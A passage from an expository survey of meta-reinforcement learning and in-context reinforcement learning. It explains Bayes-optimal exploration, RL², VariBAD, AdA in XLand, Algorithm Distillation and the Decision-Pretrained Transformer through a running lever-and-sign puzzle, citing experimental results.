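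Guez and colleagues avoid listing the beliefs. Before each move, their algorithm, BAMCP, runs many imaginary games from the current position, each using one task drawn from the belief. Posterior sampling also draws a task from the belief, but BAMCP pools the results by what the agent would have seen, so it judges each choice by its average result over all the tasks that would look the same at that point. In the lever puzzle, the games that begin with reading the sign would split into four groups, each with a known lever, and reading would score best. As the number of imaginary games grows, BAMCP converges on the Bayes-optimal policy. On a ten-by-ten grid, with about a second of planning per move, it scored 32.7, and the next best algorithm scored 21.8. A designer still has to supply the starting probabilities and a model for simulating every task.

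*Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes meta-training a network to approximate an ideal learner's updating and planning, as an alternative to doing them exactly.

Learning what the possible tasks are is a separate difficulty. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, study a learner that faces $M$ tasks, all with the same $S$ states and $A$ actions. Chance picks one task for each episode without revealing which, and at first the learner doesn't know how any of them works. Kwon and colleagues proved that in the worst case the learner needs at least on the order of

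$$\frac{(SA/M)^M}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one. With 10 states and 4 actions, the numerator is 32,768 for five tasks and about a million for ten. The bound is exponential in the number of tasks, though not in the length of the episode.

The worst case resembles a combination lock. Only one sequence of $M$ actions earns a reward, and only in one of the tasks. Every other sequence earns nothing and gives no hint, so a learner that fails can't tell whether it tried the wrong sequence or was in the wrong task.

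Kwon and colleagues also give conditions under which the cost grows only as a power of the problem's size:

- The learner finds out after each episode which task it was. Nothing else is needed in this case.
- Any two tasks give measurably different results for every action in every state, and the learner starts with a roughly correct model of each task.
- The learner has no such model, but the tasks differ in that way, short sequences of actions are enough to distinguish them statistically, and a known exploration policy reaches every state reasonably often in every task.

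In a test with 7 tasks and 15 states, the algorithm reached the best policy when it was told after each episode which task it had faced. When it had to infer the task, it did equally well if it started from a good initial model, but settled on a worse policy if it started from a random one.

The condition that every action must distinguish the tasks is demanding. Even the lever puzzle violates it, because pulling lever 1 gives the same result whether lever 3 or lever 4 is the right one. The puzzle is still easy, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Telling the learner which task it faced after each episode is much easier to arrange, since a program that generates tasks, like XLand-MiniGrid's, stores this information and can supply it during training. That still wouldn't make a million unrelated tasks learnable, because Kwon and colleagues' algorithm builds a separate model for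 each one. Training on millions of generated tasks is presumably feasible only because the tasks share so much.

### Visible tasks that are still uncertain

So far, the task has been hidden because the agent's observations leave it out. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that an agent can be in the same position even when its observations include everything it needs.

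Their example is a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map at the entrance. With only a few zoos to train on, the robot can learn all their maps perfectly, so reading the map is the best policy there. In a new zoo the robot may misread the map, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is the better policy.

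In one experiment, an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture. It lost a point for each wrong answer and kept guessing until it was right. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to give one answer per picture, so on new pictures it was either right immediately or repeated the same mistake until the attempt ended. Two other versions did better on new pictures, one by guessing at random after a mistake and the other by trying the labels from most to least likely. All three performed equally well in training.

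Suppose an agent correctly gives "shirt" a probability of 80% and "coat" 20%. If it tries "shirt" first and then "coat", it makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. If it always says "shirt", it averages 4 in an attempt that allows twenty guesses. An agent without memory can't rule out labels it has already tried, so its best option is to randomise. Ghosh and colleagues show that it should choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of that label's likelihood. Here that means saying "shirt" two thirds of the time, which gives 0.8 wrong guesses on average.

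The agent forms a belief from the training tasks about what new tasks are like. Ghosh and colleagues define a POMDP in which each episode starts with an environment drawn at random from that belief. They call it the epistemic POMDP because the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge. They prove that a policy's expected score on new tasks equals its score in this POMDP, provided that the prior is correct. The best policy therefore generally needs memory, even if each observation shows the full state. It may also include actions that are not the best in any of the possible environments, just as reading the sign is never the best move for an agent that already knows the right lever.

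Ghosh and colleagues also tested a practical method called LEEP on four video games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates levels by program. LEEP trains four policies on overlapping samples of the 200 training levels and penalises them for disagreeing. It beat a standard algorithm on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. When the maze game had only 50 training levels, the standard algorithm ended up worse on new mazes than the random policy it started from, but LEEP did not. The results support hedging against uncertainty, but because the policies have no memory, the experiments don't test whether an agent can learn from its mistakes within an episode.

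### When the starting probabilities are wrong

A learner is ideal only relative to a particular $p(w)$. Duff defines optimal learning relative to the environments the agent is likely to meet, and Guez and colleagues describe their solution as the best course of action given the agent's prior belief. Neither definition covers an agent whose prior is wrong.

Errors in the probabilities tend to lower the agent's score only slightly. Suppose the agent believes that lever 1 works in 70% of episodes and each of the other three in 10%. It expects 9.4 points from pulling lever 1 first and 9 from reading the sign, so it pulls the lever. If all four levers are in fact equally likely, it averages 8.5 points, half a point less than it would have earned by reading the sign.

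Leaving out the true task is much worse. Bayes's rule updates each task's probability by multiplying it, so a task that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the agent sees. Suppose none of the four levers works and the door opens only when the agent knocks. If the agent assumes that the right lever always works, every probability is zero after each lever has failed once, and the formula divides zero by zero. If it assumes that the right lever works only 90% of the time, the four failures shrink all four probabilities by the same factor, and rescaling returns them to ¼. The agent can then repeat this cycle for the rest of the episode without ever considering knocking.

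One remedy is to include more tasks in the prior, but each one gives the agent more to rule out. If no sign shows which of $n$ equally likely levers is correct, the agent pulls $(n-1)/2$ wrong levers on average before finding the right one.

According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, networks that adapt through memory alone often struggle with tasks outside the range they trained on, while methods that keep adjusting the policy by trial and error can still learn such tasks, given enough experience. A robot chef that adapts through memory might touch a hot stove only once before learning to avoid it, but if it had never seen a stove in training, it would be unlikely to learn to cook on one. A chef that learns by trial and error could eventually learn to do so, after burning itself several times.

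## How can a network learn to adapt without changing its weights?

Duan et al. and Wang et al. showed in 2016 that meta-training can use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Duan's group called the method RL² because a slow reinforcement learning algorithm, which changes the weights, trains a network that behaves like a fast one.

### RL² step by step

Training repeats the following steps:

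1. Chance picks a task from $p(w)$, and the program clears the network's memory.
2. At every step, the network receives the current observation, its own last action, the reward for that action and a flag that shows whether an attempt has just ended. It updates its memory and gives a probability for each possible action.
3. When an attempt ends, the environment resets but the memory stays as it is.
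4. After the last attempt, a new episode starts with a new task and an empty memory.
5. After many episodes, the training algorithm changes the weights so that actions followed by a high total reward over the rest of the episode become more likely.

The flag lets the network distinguish a reset from an effect of its own action. Wang's group used no flag, but in its lever problems it gave the network a count of the steps so far.

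Although this procedure has no explicit instruction to explore, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* points out that the need to explore is implicit in maximising reward over several attempts. The training algorithm credits each action with the reward that comes after it in the episode, so in the lever puzzle with a sign, reading the sign gets credit for the nine points that follow. If the program cleared the memory after every pull, the sign would be useless and the network would learn to ignore it.

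This incentive appears only once the network can use what it finds. A network that hasn't yet learned to pull the lever named on the sign gains nothing from reading it, so both parts of the strategy have to arise together by chance during training. Most training algorithms also discount later rewards, which weakens the incentive to give up early reward for information.

Duan and colleagues tested RL² on levers that each paid out with their own unknown probability. They compared it with Thompson sampling and with the Gittins index, a calculation that gives the Bayes-optimal choice when there is no fixed last pull and later rewards count for less. These are some of the average rewards:

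| Levers | Pulls | Random choice | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² performed about as well as the Gittins index until the episodes became long. To find out why it then did worse, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index's choices, and it matched the index's score. The network could therefore carry out the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it.

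In small random environments with ten states and five actions, RL² again scored higher than the best hand-designed algorithm with few attempts per episode, but lower with many. The scores were 156.2 for RL² and 150.2 for the best hand-designed algorithm with 10 attempts, and 1,913.7 and 1,973.9 with 100.

In a third experiment, the agent had two attempts to find a target in a maze that it saw through a first-person camera. It took 52.4 steps on average to reach the target in the first attempt and 39.1 in the second. In mazes larger than any it had trained on, the average fell from 180.1 to 151.8. Occasionally the agent seemed to forget where the target was and searched again. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly between runs.

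A network can learn a strategy very different from the algorithm that trained it. Wang and colleagues gave a network two levers whose odds of reward drifted during the episode, quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. The trained network gave more weight to recent results when the odds were changing fast, and it beat a standard learning rule that used the single fixed learning rate that worked best on average across episodes. In another test, the network behaved as if it were planning ahead with a model of the environment, although the algorithm that trained it builds no such model. They note that this behaviour has other possible explanations.

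### Why the optimum is Bayes-optimal

RL² maximises the same measure that defines the Bayes-optimal policy, so perfect training would produce that policy. It is less clear how a network that never computes Bayes's rule could learn to act as if it did.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain this by looking at the training data. Suppose the network only has to predict the next observation $x$ from the history $h$, and training minimises the average of $-\log q(x \mid h)$, where $q(x \mid h)$ is the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. Many tasks could have produced the same history. Among all the training episodes that begin with $h$, the share that comes from task $w$ is $p(w \mid h)$, the belief that Bayes's rule would give. The prediction with the lowest average loss is therefore

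$$q^*(x \mid h) = \sum_w p(w \mid h)\,P^w(x \mid h).$$

The lever puzzle shows this. Suppose the agent pulls lever 1 first in 4,000 training episodes. The door opens in about 1,000 of them. In the other 3,000, levers 2, 3 and 4 each work about 1,000 times, so if the agent pulls lever 2 next, the door opens in about a third of these episodes. A network that fits the data learns to predict ⅓, which is also the learner's belief after one failure. The network only has to fit averages, because the proportions in the sampled episodes already match the probabilities given by Bayes's rule.

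The average reward that follows an action after history $h$ is likewise an average over the tasks that could have led to $h$, weighted by the belief. The memory only needs to store what determines the belief, not the whole history.

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) states that the result depends on the network being able to represent the best policy and on training finding the global optimum. In Duan's imitation experiment, the network could represent the best policy, but training did not find the global optimum.

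The theory holds up well on simple problems. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained networks with exact Bayesian players on prediction and lever problems. The two behaved alike, and each could approximately simulate the other's internal computation. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) also found signs that these networks' memory acts as a belief. Both studies used small problems, and the argument covers only tasks drawn from the training distribution.

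### Networks that keep an explicit belief

With RL², reward alone decides what goes into the memory. An alternative is to train part of the network to represent the belief directly. *VariBAD* (2019) does this without ever telling the network which task it is facing. Its parts are:

- **An encoder**, a recurrent network that reads the history so far. It outputs the mean and variance of a bell-shaped distribution over a short list of numbers, $m$, which stands for the task.
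- **A policy**, which receives the current state together with that mean and variance. It can therefore behave differently when the encoder is unsure.
- **A decoder**, which takes a sample of $m$ and predicts the states and rewards of the whole episode, including the steps still to come. Only training uses it.

If $\tau$ stands for the states and rewards of the episode, the encoder and decoder learn by maximising, at each step $t$,

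$$\mathbb{E}_{q(m \mid h_t)}\big[\log p(\tau \mid m)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(m \mid h_t)\,\|\,q(m \mid h_{t-1})\big).$$

The first term is high when $m$ predicts the episode well. The second measures how far the belief has moved since the previous step, so the encoder is penalized for changes that don't improve its predictions. The full training objective is the sum of these terms over all steps, multiplied by a constant, plus the ordinary reward objective.

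In the lever puzzle, the decoder would have to predict the results of later pulls, so the encoder would have to record which levers had already failed. It would learn to do this even from episodes in which the agent never opened the door. In a small grid world with a hidden goal, *VariBAD* performed nearly as well as the Bayes-optimal agent, and from the third attempt on it matched an agent that knew where the goal was.

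Jiang and colleagues gave the network more help in their simplified Alchemy. Their agent uses a partial model of the game that includes only the cube of stone appearances. The transformer gives a probability for each of the cube's 12 edges. During training it receives the correct answers, which are the true edges and each stone's corner. Of the 109 such cubes in Alchemy, Jiang and colleagues set aside 11 for tuning and 10 for the final test.

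The agent chooses potions with a planning method called value iteration, not with the network. Once the agent has drawn a guess at the cube, value iteration works backwards from the most valuable corner, giving a high value to corners one potion away, a slightly lower value to corners two potions away, and so on. The agent then uses a potion that leads to a corner with a higher value. This separates learning the rules from planning with them, but the designer has to know beforehand what form the rules take.

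The In-Context Pure Explorer (ICPE) aims only to identify the true hypothesis, with no reward to collect along the way. Russo, Welch and Pacchiano (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*, train one transformer to give a probability for each hypothesis and another to choose the next query. The querying network loses a point for every query, and when it stops, it earns $\lambda$ times the probability of the most likely hypothesis. Training raises $\lambda$ when accuracy is below the target, to encourage more queries, and lowers it when accuracy is above the target.

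The network learned binary search this way. It had to find a number between 1 and 256 by guessing and being told whether each guess was too high or too low. On 100 new tasks it always found the number, taking 6.6 guesses on average and never more than 8, the lowest maximum possible. In lever problems like Wang's, where one lever's payoff is a clue, it stopped after close to the theoretical minimum number of pulls. It also learned to recognise handwritten digits from at most 12 of an image's 36 patches, with the help of a classifier trained on whole images. It got 91% right, compared with 25% when the patches were chosen at random.

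Russo and colleagues limit the method to a finite list of hypotheses, and training requires knowing which one is true in each task. Generated tasks come with that answer, but for a game like those in ARC-AGI-3, it isn't clear who would write the list.

### AdA

In 2023, Bauer and colleagues at DeepMind applied the RL² method on a far larger scale, training AdA (Adaptive Agent) in XLand 2.0. At each step, AdA receives a camera image, the goal, the visible parts of the rules, its last action and reward, the time left and the number of attempts left. Because AdA always sees the goal, it has to infer hidden rules but never a hidden goal.

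The memory is a transformer that can look back over about 1,800 steps, or six of the longest attempts. The single-player version has 353 million weights, about half of them in the transformer. A plain recurrent network of the same size, the type used in 2016, failed to adapt in this world. It reached most of the transformer's performance once it could also look up its own past states.

Most random XLand tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent much, so Bauer and colleagues compared two ways of choosing tasks:

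- **No-op filtering** runs the agent and a player that does nothing ten times each on a candidate task. It accepts the task if doing nothing earns little, the agent isn't already good at it, and the agent's results vary and differ from those of the idle player.
- **Prioritised level replay** keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks on which the agent's predictions of its own reward are furthest off. It counts only errors in the last attempt, because errors in earlier attempts are a normal part of exploring.

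Both methods did much better than random selection. Prioritised replay did best, especially when the agent had many attempts, and the final AdA trained with it.

Large models also needed a teacher. Bauer and colleagues first trained a smaller agent, then had AdA learn to match its choices during the first four billion steps. A transformer with 265 million weights did worse than one with 23 million when neither had a teacher, but clearly better when both did.

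Bauer and colleagues trained agents on a pool of 25 billion tasks, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 sets of rules and goals, and on a smaller pool of 200 million. Among models of the same size, those trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks. The gap was greatest on the tasks where agents did worst, and it was wider for a larger model, which suggests that large models overfit a small pool more easily. The variety of worlds also affected how well large models did. When every task took place in one empty room, performance fell as models grew beyond 42 million transformer weights, whereas in varied worlds it kept improving up to at least 75 million.

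Bauer and colleagues tested the agent on 1,000 generated tasks whose combination of goal and rules did not appear in the training pool. This excludes exact copies, but a test task could still closely resemble a training task. They divided the agent's reward in its last attempt by the reward of an agent whose weights had been trained further on the test tasks, so a score of 1 is roughly the best achievable.

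AdA scored above 0.8 on 40% of the tasks with one attempt and on 72% with 13 attempts, although it never had more than six attempts in training. Its 20th-percentile score across the tasks rose from 0.04 to 0.61. The weights were frozen, so the improvement has to come from the history.

AdA scored the same in its first attempt whether it had one attempt or eight, even though it could see how many were left. This result fits the theory of RL² less well, because an ideal learner sometimes gives up early reward for information when it has time to benefit from it. Bauer and colleagues suggest that giving up early reward may never be worthwhile in XLand, or that discounting made the agent short-sighted.

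For comparison, 100 people played the 30 handwritten single-player tasks after practising on 23 others. Each person had one, two, three, five or eight attempts at a given task, and about 19 people played each combination of task and number of attempts. Median scores rose with more attempts for both people and AdA. When Bauer and colleagues rescaled each group's scores using that group's own lowest and highest scores, AdA's curve lay above the human one.

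This supports the claim that AdA improves within as few attempts as people do. It doesn't show that AdA plays as well as they do, because the rescaling removes differences in the level of performance. AdA and the human players also had very different preparation. AdA trained for 100 billion steps, which is more than a century of continuous play even if each step lasts only a thirtieth of a second. Some of the human players also had to cope with network lag.

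### Training costs

Training AdA took five weeks on 64 Google TPUs, one week for the teacher and four for AdA itself, and its performance was still improving at the end. Larger models performed better given the same amount of experience. When the amount of computing was held fixed, though, performance peaked at 57 million transformer weights and fell for larger models.

XLand-MiniGrid made generating experience much faster. Nikulin and colleagues used it to train a simple RL² agent with a recurrent network at nearly six million steps per second on several graphics processors. A trillion steps take about two days at that speed, although tasks with more rules run more slowly. They then tested the agent on 4,096 tasks, with 25 attempts at each.

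The agent scored far below the best possible, especially on the 20% of tasks where it did worst. Nikulin and colleagues recommend judging agents by that 20%, because easy tasks dominate the average. On the hardest set of tasks, even training for a trillion steps, ten times as many as AdA, didn't improve the results much. AdA's results suggest that a better memory and a curriculum might help, but the two agents played in different environments, so comparing their scores can't confirm this.

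### Sparse rewards

A network can't learn to explore well if it almost never receives a reward during training, because the training algorithm treats exploration that leads to no reward the same as standing still.

*State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 XLand-MiniGrid tasks that give a single reward at the end of a successful attempt. Besides choosing actions, the agent has to predict a short text about its situation, including its position, the goal, the next subgoal and what it is carrying. The simulator writes the correct text for training, and the agent never receives it as input. Like the decoder in *VariBAD*, predicting the text gives the network something to learn from at every step, even when there is no reward.

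Nasir and colleagues sorted the tasks into four groups of 15 and compared the agent with one that had no text to predict:

| What the task requires | Result |
|---|---|
| Reaching or holding an object that is already on the grid | Both agents succeeded |
| Making an object, then reaching or holding it | The agent that predicted text did better on all 15 |
| Making an object, then putting it beside another | It did better on 40%, and both agents failed on the rest |
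| Lining up two objects as one of the steps in making another | Both agents failed |

The agents seem to have trained on one task at a time, with changing weights, so this isn't a test of in-context adaptation. But that makes the failures more significant, because if an agent can't learn such a task in ten million steps devoted to it, a network that has to adapt to thousands of similar tasks will rarely solve one during training.

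Another approach is to give the agent more reachable goals. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), the agent first trains on goals that it sets for itself, without the designer's rewards, and then faces XLand-MiniGrid's own goals. A self-set goal can be to have a certain number of each object on the grid, or to reproduce an exact arrangement of the objects and the agent's position. The choice between these determines which skills the agent practises and how easily they carry over to XLand-MiniGrid's goals.

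### Outside the training family

Nikulin and colleagues also removed some types of goal from training and tested the agent on tasks with those goals. Performance dropped sharply on every task set they tried, including the trivial one, whose tasks have no rules. The agent could still move around and handle objects, so it had presumably learned to search for the kinds of goal from training.

Wang and colleagues had found the same weakness in a much simpler setting. They trained networks on pairs of levers whose chances of paying out always added up to 100%. If one lever pays 75% of the time, the other pays 25%, so pulling either lever gives the agent information about both. On such pairs, these networks performed almost as well as the Gittins index. On pairs of unrelated levers, they did worse than networks trained on unrelated levers, because they had learned quickly by assuming that a bad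 result from one lever meant the other was good, and this was no longer true.

Networks can transfer well within a family of tasks. In the same study, networks trained on linked levers with very different odds did about as well on levers with nearly equal odds as networks trained on nearly equal odds. But networks trained only on the hardest pairs, where the odds were nearly equal, transferred poorly to easier ones. ICPE's accuracy and number of queries barely changed when Russo and colleagues moderately shifted the range of its lever problems.

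Later work has applied the method to language models, which start with far broader knowledge than a network trained from scratch. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) compared ordinary reinforcement learning with meta-training on the puzzle games Sokoban and MineSweeper, then made the games harder by adding boxes or mines. Both models got worse as the difficulty rose, but the meta-trained one stayed ahead at every level, by 10% on the hardest Sokoban setting and 5% on the hardest MineSweeper setting. The harder versions kept the rules and goals of the training games, so the gain is weak evidence of how the model would do in a game with new rules.

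## Can adaptation be learned from recorded behaviour?

Meta-training by trial and error needs environments that the network can play in for billions of steps, and it stalls when rewards are rare. The alternative is to record other agents on many tasks and train a transformer to predict their actions, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. The transformer does not act in any environment during training.

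An expert on a familiar task has nothing left to find out, so recordings of its behaviour show no searching.

### Copying a learner

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, recorded beginners instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Pick a task at random and train an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on it until it plays well.
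2. Save every observation, action and reward along the way, from the first clumsy attempts to the last good ones. Repeat this for thousands of tasks.
3. Cut random stretches out of these learning histories, each covering several attempts, and train one transformer to predict every action from what came before it.
4. Freeze the weights and start a new task with an empty context. The transformer acts, and its own observations, actions and rewards fill the context.

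Training minimises the sum of $-\log q(a_t \mid h_t)$ over all recorded steps, where $q(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability the transformer gives the recorded action. Rewards appear only as input, in the history $h_t$, and the loss has no term for maximising them. The transformer improves during an episode because it imitates recorded agents that improved.

Laskin and colleagues tested the method mainly in two small worlds that many later papers reuse. In Dark Room, the agent starts in the middle of a 9-by-9 grid. It knows its coordinates but can't see the goal, which is one of the 81 cells. An attempt lasts 20 steps, and the agent earns a point for each step it spends on the goal. A harder version has a 17-by-17 grid and gives a point only once per attempt. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent has 50 steps to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, for one point each. With 81 possible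 places for each, there are 6,561 tasks. Both worlds hide only locations, whereas in XLand-MiniGrid the agent has to work out how objects interact.

After training on 2,000 learning histories, the transformer learned new tasks in both worlds as well as an RL² agent trained for a billion steps. It was nearly optimal in Dark Key-to-Door, although most of the tasks were new to it. In a 3D water maze with camera images, its performance was within 13% of RL²'s.

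A transformer trained only on recordings of experts failed to explore in most settings. Laskin and colleagues compared it with a transformer trained on recordings of agents as they learned. In one test, they filled both transformers' contexts with recordings of a partly trained agent. The transformer trained on experts improved slightly and then stayed at about that agent's level, while the other kept improving until it was nearly optimal.

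### Why the context has to span several attempts

If the context holds only the last ten steps of one attempt, the recorded agent's policy barely changes within it, so the best way to predict its next move is to assume the policy stays the same. A transformer trained this way copies whatever level of play it sees, as language models also do.

A context that spans several attempts includes the agent's improvement. For example, the agent may find a goal in the top left corner in one attempt and go that way more often in the next few. To predict those later moves, the transformer has to use the location of the earlier reward. Laskin and colleagues saw the first signs of adaptation when the context was about as long as one attempt, but nearly optimal learning required a context of two to four attempts.

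The transformer learned faster than the algorithm it copied when it was trained on only every tenth attempt of a recording. Each attempt in its context then showed ten attempts' worth of progress over the one before, and the transformer reproduced these larger jumps. The original algorithms still reached slightly higher final scores.

A transformer's computation grows with the square of the context length. In *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) added a second transformer that compresses older steps into a short list of numbers. This cut the computation per action by 81% in Dark Room and 58% in Dark Key-to-Door, and the compressed version scored higher than the original method in both.

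### Predicting the best action instead

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained the Decision-Pretrained Transformer to predict the best action in a given state, using that state and a set of recorded steps from the same task. Somebody who knows the task has to supply the best action for each training example. The recorded steps can come from random play and need not show any improvement.

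In a new task, the set of steps starts empty. The transformer gives a probability for each action, and the agent samples an action from those probabilities. When the attempt ends, the agent adds its steps to the set.

In the puzzle with four levers, the transformer learns to give each lever a probability that matches an ideal learner's belief, because the training labels occur in those proportions. Choosing levers at random with these probabilities is posterior sampling, so the agent explores without being trained to. On problems with five levers and noisy rewards, Lee and colleagues found that the transformer did as well as standard exploration algorithms.

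They proved that the method matches posterior sampling exactly under three main conditions:

- The transformer fits its training data perfectly, and the data cover every situation that can arise.
- Whoever collected the steps chose actions using only what they had observed, with no secret knowledge of the task.
- The transformer also receives the states and actions of the current attempt so far.

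The third condition keeps the agent from changing its guess at every step. Posterior sampling follows one guess for a while, but an agent that guesses again at each step may head towards one possible goal, then another, and reach neither. The experiments used a simpler version without this extra input, so the theorem describes them only approximately, except in lever problems, where each attempt is a single action.

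The theorem also implies that any two collectors that meet the second condition and cover the same situations lead to the same trained transformer, so the method depends less on who made the recordings. In one experiment, the rewards of different levers were related, but the algorithm that collected the steps ignored this. The transformer learned the relation and clearly outperformed that algorithm.

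Lee and colleagues also used a 10-by-10 Dark Room and kept 20 goals out of training. Given recordings of random play that averaged 1.1 points, the transformer scored 61.5. Starting with no recordings, it solved new tasks faster than Algorithm Distillation and ended with a higher score than RL². The training labels were the best actions, which are easy to compute in Dark Room but usually unavailable. Using labels from ordinary trained agents instead gave results that were about as good.

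### A test on thousands of tasks

Dark Room is small enough for a researcher to record most of its tasks. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024), in *XLand-100B*, made a much larger set of recordings from XLand-MiniGrid, with about 113 billion steps on 28,876 tasks. Collecting it took 50,000 hours of graphics-processor time, in three stages:

1. They trained one agent on 65,000 tasks with the rules and goals visible, because agents that started from scratch often never earned a reward on the hardest tasks.
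2. They hid the rules and goals, trained a copy of this agent separately on each of 30,000 tasks for a billion steps, and saved part of the experience.
3. They removed damaged recordings and tasks on which the agent still scored below 0.3. To supply labels for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, they noted what the final agent would have done at every recorded step.

A smaller set, XLand-Trivial-20B, covers 10,000 tasks with a hidden goal and no rules.

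Nikulin and colleagues trained both methods on these recordings and tested them for 500 attempts on each of 1,024 new tasks. With the smaller set, Algorithm Distillation's score rose from about 0.28 to 0.4. The recorded agents had finished at an average of 0.92, but after about half a billion steps of practice on each task. With the larger set, Algorithm Distillation reached a similar score faster. Even on tasks from its training set, the transformer did well only when there were few rules. The recordings may be partly responsible, because agents that have already trained on many tasks often score well from the start, which leaves less improvement to copy.

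The Decision-Pretrained Transformer didn't adapt at all, even on the tasks without rules. To find out why, Nikulin and colleagues ran it in Dark Key-to-Door. When the observation showed whether the agent already had the key, the model learned to find both the key and the door. Without that information, it found the key but not the door.

The transformer can infer where the key and the door are from the recorded steps, since their locations stay the same for the whole episode. But the steps come in no particular order and exclude the current attempt, so they don't show whether the agent has picked up the key this time. The method therefore infers the hidden task without tracking the hidden state.

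### Inherited exploration

Ma and colleagues worked out what Algorithm Distillation would do if training were perfect. If $\phi$ is the algorithm that made the recordings, the transformer's policy would be

$$\pi^*(a \mid h) = \sum_w p(w \mid h)\,P_\phi(a \mid h, w),$$

where $P_\phi(a \mid h, w)$ is the probability that the recorded algorithm takes action $a$ after history $h$ in task $w$. Ma and colleagues call this posterior sampling, although the formula plays whatever the recorded algorithm would do and not the best policy for a guessed task.

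When $h$ is the complete history, the sum reduces to the recorded algorithm, because that algorithm doesn't know the task either and its next action depends only on $h$. The belief matters when the transformer sees only part of what the algorithm saw, for example every tenth attempt. The transformer then predicts the actions of an agent with more experience than the context shows, which is probably why it can learn faster than the recorded algorithm.

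The transformer still can't learn to take an action that its teacher never took. If all the recordings for the puzzle with the sign come from an algorithm that tries the levers in turn, the transformer will give reading the sign a probability of zero. It will average 8.5 points, while an ideal learner gets 9. Ma and colleagues ran into a similar problem in practice. The algorithm behind their Dark Key-to-Door recordings played poorly, and both versions of distillation scored below methods that had received optimal actions or target scores.

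Copying an existing algorithm's way of exploring can also help an agent adapt when test problems differ from training problems. Laskin and colleagues trained agents on problems with ten levers in which the reward was under an odd-numbered lever 95% of the time, then tested them on problems that favoured even-numbered levers. The distilled transformer did nearly as well as the careful general-purpose algorithm it had copied. RL², which had learned from reward alone, adapted much less well.

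The Decision-Pretrained Transformer has a different limitation. Its labels come from someone who knows the task and doesn't need the sign, so the correct label is always a lever. If a random player sometimes read the sign in the training data, the transformer would learn what the number means and could use it when a recording contained it. But it would never choose to read the sign, so it would also average 8.5.

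Labels from a good learner who doesn't know the task would fix this. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) allows such labels because its framework separates the algorithm that collects the history from the expert that supplies the actions to predict. It treats the Decision-Pretrained Transformer as a special case. If the expert were an ideal learner, its first action would be to read the sign, and the transformer would copy that. Duan and colleagues had already shown that this works for levers, where their network matched the Gittins index by imitating it. Such an expert is hard to find for a complicated environment like XLand-MiniGrid.

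### Learning from poor recordings

Both methods treat training as prediction and do not try to maximise reward. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the transformer and the recordings, but trains the transformer to estimate the total future reward after each possible action. The transformer then takes the action with the highest estimate. Recordings of bad play are useful for this because they show which actions earned little reward.

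The transformer may overestimate the value of actions that are rare in the recordings, since it can't try them out. The version that did best on new tasks has a penalty that keeps its choices close to the recorded ones. Across many sets of Dark Room and Dark Key-to-Door recordings, it scored 28.8% higher than Algorithm Distillation on average, while a version without any such safeguard scored 16.6% higher.

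Tarasov and colleagues also divided the learning histories into thirds. With only the first third, when the recorded agents still played badly, Algorithm Distillation never scored above 0.4, where an expert scores 1, and the reward-maximising versions did much better. With only the last third, Algorithm Distillation was competitive as long as the recordings covered many tasks, which is somewhat surprising because nearly expert play contains little improvement to copy. When the attempts were shuffled, which destroys the order that Algorithm Distillation relies on, it did worse than the reward-maximising versions in all but one comparison.

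On a 1% sample of XLand-Trivial-20B, the new versions scored between 0.40 and 0.46, while Algorithm Distillation scored 0.22. Nikulin and colleagues had needed a hundred times as much data to get Algorithm Distillation to about 0.4.

Reward-maximising training still depends on what the recordings contain. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) describes a model trained only on recorded data that can guide its own exploration in new environments. Given recordings of random play in simple grid worlds, it found the best policy after a few attempts. In FrozenLake, where the goal lies behind holes that end an attempt, random play rarely reaches the goal, and both the model and a standard planning algorithm given the same data learned slowly.

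Recordings can also lack examples of the rules changing. Tarasov and colleagues recorded agents in two versions of Dark Room with different rules; for example, one version could reverse the direction keys. Each recording came from a single version. They then tested the methods in a room where each half followed the rules of a different version. All the methods did worse there than in an ordinary room, although the reward-maximising ones still did best. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, warns that recordings of unchanging tasks may teach a model to keep relying on behaviour that earned high rewards earlier. It advises against simply deleting low-scoring attempts, because these may show when old knowledge stopped being true.

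### Recovering from a bad attempt

Algorithm Distillation sometimes gets worse during an episode. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that after an unlucky attempt in Dark Room, it often kept playing badly and recovered slowly. They attribute this to the transformer estimating how good its actions are from the rewards in its context, which are a noisy measure after only a few attempts.

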